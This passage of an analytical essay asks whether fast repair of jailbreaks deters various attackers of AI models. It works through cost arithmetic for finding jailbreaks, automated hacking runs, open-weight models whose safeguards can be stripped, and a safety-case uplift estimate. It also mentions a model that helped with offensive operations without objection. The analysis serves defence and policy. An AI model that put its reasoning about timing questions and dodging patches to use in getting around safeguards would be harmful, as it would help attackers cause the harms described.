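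That is a substantial obstacle only if the attacker has to spread the questions out. An attacker who knows all 60 in advance can ask one a minute and finish in an hour. The rest of the project may take months, but the attacker no longer needs the model for it. Fast repair interferes only with questions that come up during the project, such as why a step failed. These may well be the questions on which a novice most needs help, but their number will vary greatly between kinds of harm.

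The reply also applies better to novices than to experts. An expert may lack only one piece of a plan, and so may need fewer answers and be more likely to succeed with them. Clymer and colleagues restrict their argument to novices, so it leaves out some of the most dangerous attackers.

Fast repair is less of a deterrent when models can act on their own, at least in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model works through the steps in one continuous run, which costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. None of the models compared in the post finishes reliably, and real attacks would be harder because the simulated network has no human defenders. But a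 model can turn a person's long project into a single session, which may be short enough to finish before even a fast patch.

Peng and colleagues' warning therefore still applies to experts, to questions that an attacker can ask all at once, and increasingly to automated hacking. In these cases, developers have to prevent the first successful jailbreak. They can make jailbreaks harder to find or find them before attackers do. They can also hold back answers on the most dangerous topics until a slower check has finished, which delays answers to a small share of requests.

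### State-backed groups

A government can afford to search again after every patch. Suppose a state-backed group wants access every day of the year, the developer patches each jailbreak within a day, and an expert needs six hours to find the next. The group needs 365 jailbreaks and 2,190 hours of work, slightly more than one full-time expert can provide. At $108 an hour, that work costs about $237,000. Even if patches made each search ten times as long, 12 experts could keep up.

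Governments already pay much more for comparable tools. RAND has estimated that a programme to keep at least five cyber weapons working would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. According to Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows*, BUSBY had supplied exploits to nation-state actors, so a market for ready-made attacks also exists. Neither source addresses whether governments buy or store jailbreaks in the same way.

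The risk of exposure may deter state-backed groups more than the cost does. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, where it could reveal a target or method. A group that values secrecy has good reason to run a model on its own computers, even if that model is weaker. Closing accounts and tracing them to their owners could push some of these groups off a hosted model, but it wouldn't end their operations.

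### Attackers who can switch models

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. FAR.AI, which published it, gives no data on how often this happens, but the argument is plausible given that one leading model costs $58 to break and another more than $14,000. FAR.AI concludes that the security of the ecosystem depends largely on the weakest models attackers can reach.

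Fast repair deters an attacker more easily when the attacker can use another model instead. Suppose a jailbroken model earns an attacker $1,000 a day, but a free model with no working safeguards earns $800. The jailbreak adds only $200 a day, so if it costs $5,000 to find, it has to last 25 days to be worthwhile, compared with five if there were no alternative. A developer that repairs jailbreaks within ten days therefore deters this attacker, who uses the free model instead. The developer could truthfully report that attacks on its own model had stopped, but if harm is proportional to earnings, total harm would have fallen by only 20%.

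Open-weight models are the hardest alternative to remove. Monitoring, guard classifiers and account closures all require control over access. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses this control once it releases the weights, and that people who have them can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 may be more robust to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but adds that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards however robust they are. Releasing a repaired version doesn't help either, because attackers can keep the old one.

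An attacker who switches to an open-weight model loses more capability the further those models trail closed ones. Epoch AI finds that, on an index combining many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days later. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 153.5 the previous November. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap was slightly wider than in October 2025.

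The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed in hacking. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on long simulated attacks. A full run cost about $46 instead of $85, and one with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a somewhat weaker open-weight model, cost $1.19. AISI warns against applying its results to other kinds of capability, so they don't show how large the gap is in biology.

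An open-weight model a few months behind the best closed models can still do much worse on the hardest tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, performed far below the newest closed models. TechInformed reports that in a test with 41 real browser flaws, K3 never ran code of its choice, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the difference roughly measures how much a perfect jailbreak would have helped an attacker who could otherwise use K3. According to The Decoder, K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without objection, so its own safeguards were no obstacle.

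Fast repair of a leading model is therefore most useful for keeping its newest abilities from attackers until open-weight models catch up. AISI describes this interval as time for defenders to prepare, for example by using the strongest models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Fixing a jailbreak that gives access only to older abilities protects much less.

### From evasion effort to estimated risk

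A developer facing a mixture of attackers needs to know how much harm remains after some of them give up. Clymer and colleagues offer a method for estimating this for novice attackers. The method is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit.

Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests chosen by experts. The developer records how much time each tester spends evading the safeguards and how many requests succeed. During the main test, the developer adds a time penalty whenever it would have closed a tester's account, because actually closing the account would interrupt the search. A second team measures how long it takes to replace an account, and experts adjust that time to account for illegal methods the testers can't use. This produces a curve, E(r), of the total time needed to get r answers past the safeguards.

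The next step is to add this time to the project. If an unprotected model would give a novice Q useful answers a day, r answers take r/Q days. With safeguards, they take

r/Q + E(r) days.

The novice's chance of success after that longer time is set equal to the chance after r/Q days with the unprotected model. Some people give up before they get that far. The expected harm per year is

attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success,

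where the average reflects how long different people persist. The risk that the model adds, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is this figure minus the expected harm if the model were not available. (Their printed formula for the second figure uses the success curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.)

The earlier project with 60 answers shows how repair speed affects the estimate. Suppose 100 novices a year attempt it, anyone who gets all the answers has a 10% chance of success, and each success causes $10 million of harm. If all the novices persisted, the expected harm would be $100 million a year. Without the model, the project takes 100 days. Each person spends seven hours a day searching. The shares of novices who persist are invented.

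| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist | Expected harm per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 5% | $5 million | – |
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 80% | $80 million | $75 million |
| One jailbreak that keeps working | 21 | 78% | $78 million | $73 million |
| A new jailbreak needed every day | 40 | 40% | $40 million | $35 million |

Daily repair cuts the uplift by about half in this example. If patches also made each search take 35 hours, the project would take 120 days with the model, longer than without it, so a sensible novice wouldn't use the model.

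Testers can measure only the evasion time. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the harm from each success, how long people persist and how likely they are to succeed without the model. Tests of the model's abilities help estimate the chance of success with an unprotected model and the number of useful answers per day, but both also involve judgement. Small errors can change the result a lot. If 60% of novices in the example, rather than 40%, would persist for 40 days, the uplift under daily repair rises from $35 million to $55 million. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them cautious.

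The number of useful answers per day must be chosen carefully because the estimated effect of fast repair depends on it. If a novice can benefit from all 60 answers on the first day, one jailbreak is enough, and the row for daily repair becomes almost the same as the row for a jailbreak that keeps working. Clymer and colleagues recommend using an upper limit for this number, but for some projects a safe upper limit would be so high that fast repair would barely change the estimate.

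They also simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, because novices need time to complete their projects. The developer allows itself one month to respond, by improving the safeguards or restricting access, so it acts in time. They admit that the month is arbitrary, and the simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more novices. They also say that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem.

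Finally, uplift depends on which other models are available. Suppose two companies each offer the unprotected model in the example. Withdrawing one would leave the expected harm at $80 million, because everyone could use the other. If each company counted its rival's model as part of the existing risk, each would calculate an uplift of zero, although together the two models add $75 million. A correct safety case for one model can therefore be a poor guide to total harm. Governments would need to assess the models together or hold them all to the same minimum safety standard.

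### The verdict for each type

These conclusions depend on the developer noticing most jailbreaks soon after their first use. If it doesn't, even attackers who sell or copy jailbreaks have time to benefit from them.

| Attacker | Deciding variable | Does fast repair deter the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers and heavy users | Daily income compared with search cost, and the chance that monitoring catches each use | Usually, unless the jailbreak is very cheap to find, the income is very high or customers pay in advance |
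| People who copy shared jailbreaks | Share of the time that a public jailbreak works | It cuts off most of their supply, though early copiers still benefit |
| Hobbyists and researchers | Reward for each new jailbreak | No, and it may encourage them; rewards for private reports can make their work useful |
| Attackers who keep a jailbreak for later | How long an unused jailbreak survives, and how much value comes on the first day of use | Not while the jailbreak is unused; frequent changes to the model make long storage risky |
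| Attackers who need only a few answers | Immediate value or budget compared with search cost | No; the developer has to prevent the first success |
| State-backed groups | Need for secrecy, since budget is rarely a limit | No; it adds a modest cost, and exposure is the greater threat |
| Attackers who can switch models | Advantage over the best available alternative | Often for the protected model, but total harm may fall only slightly |
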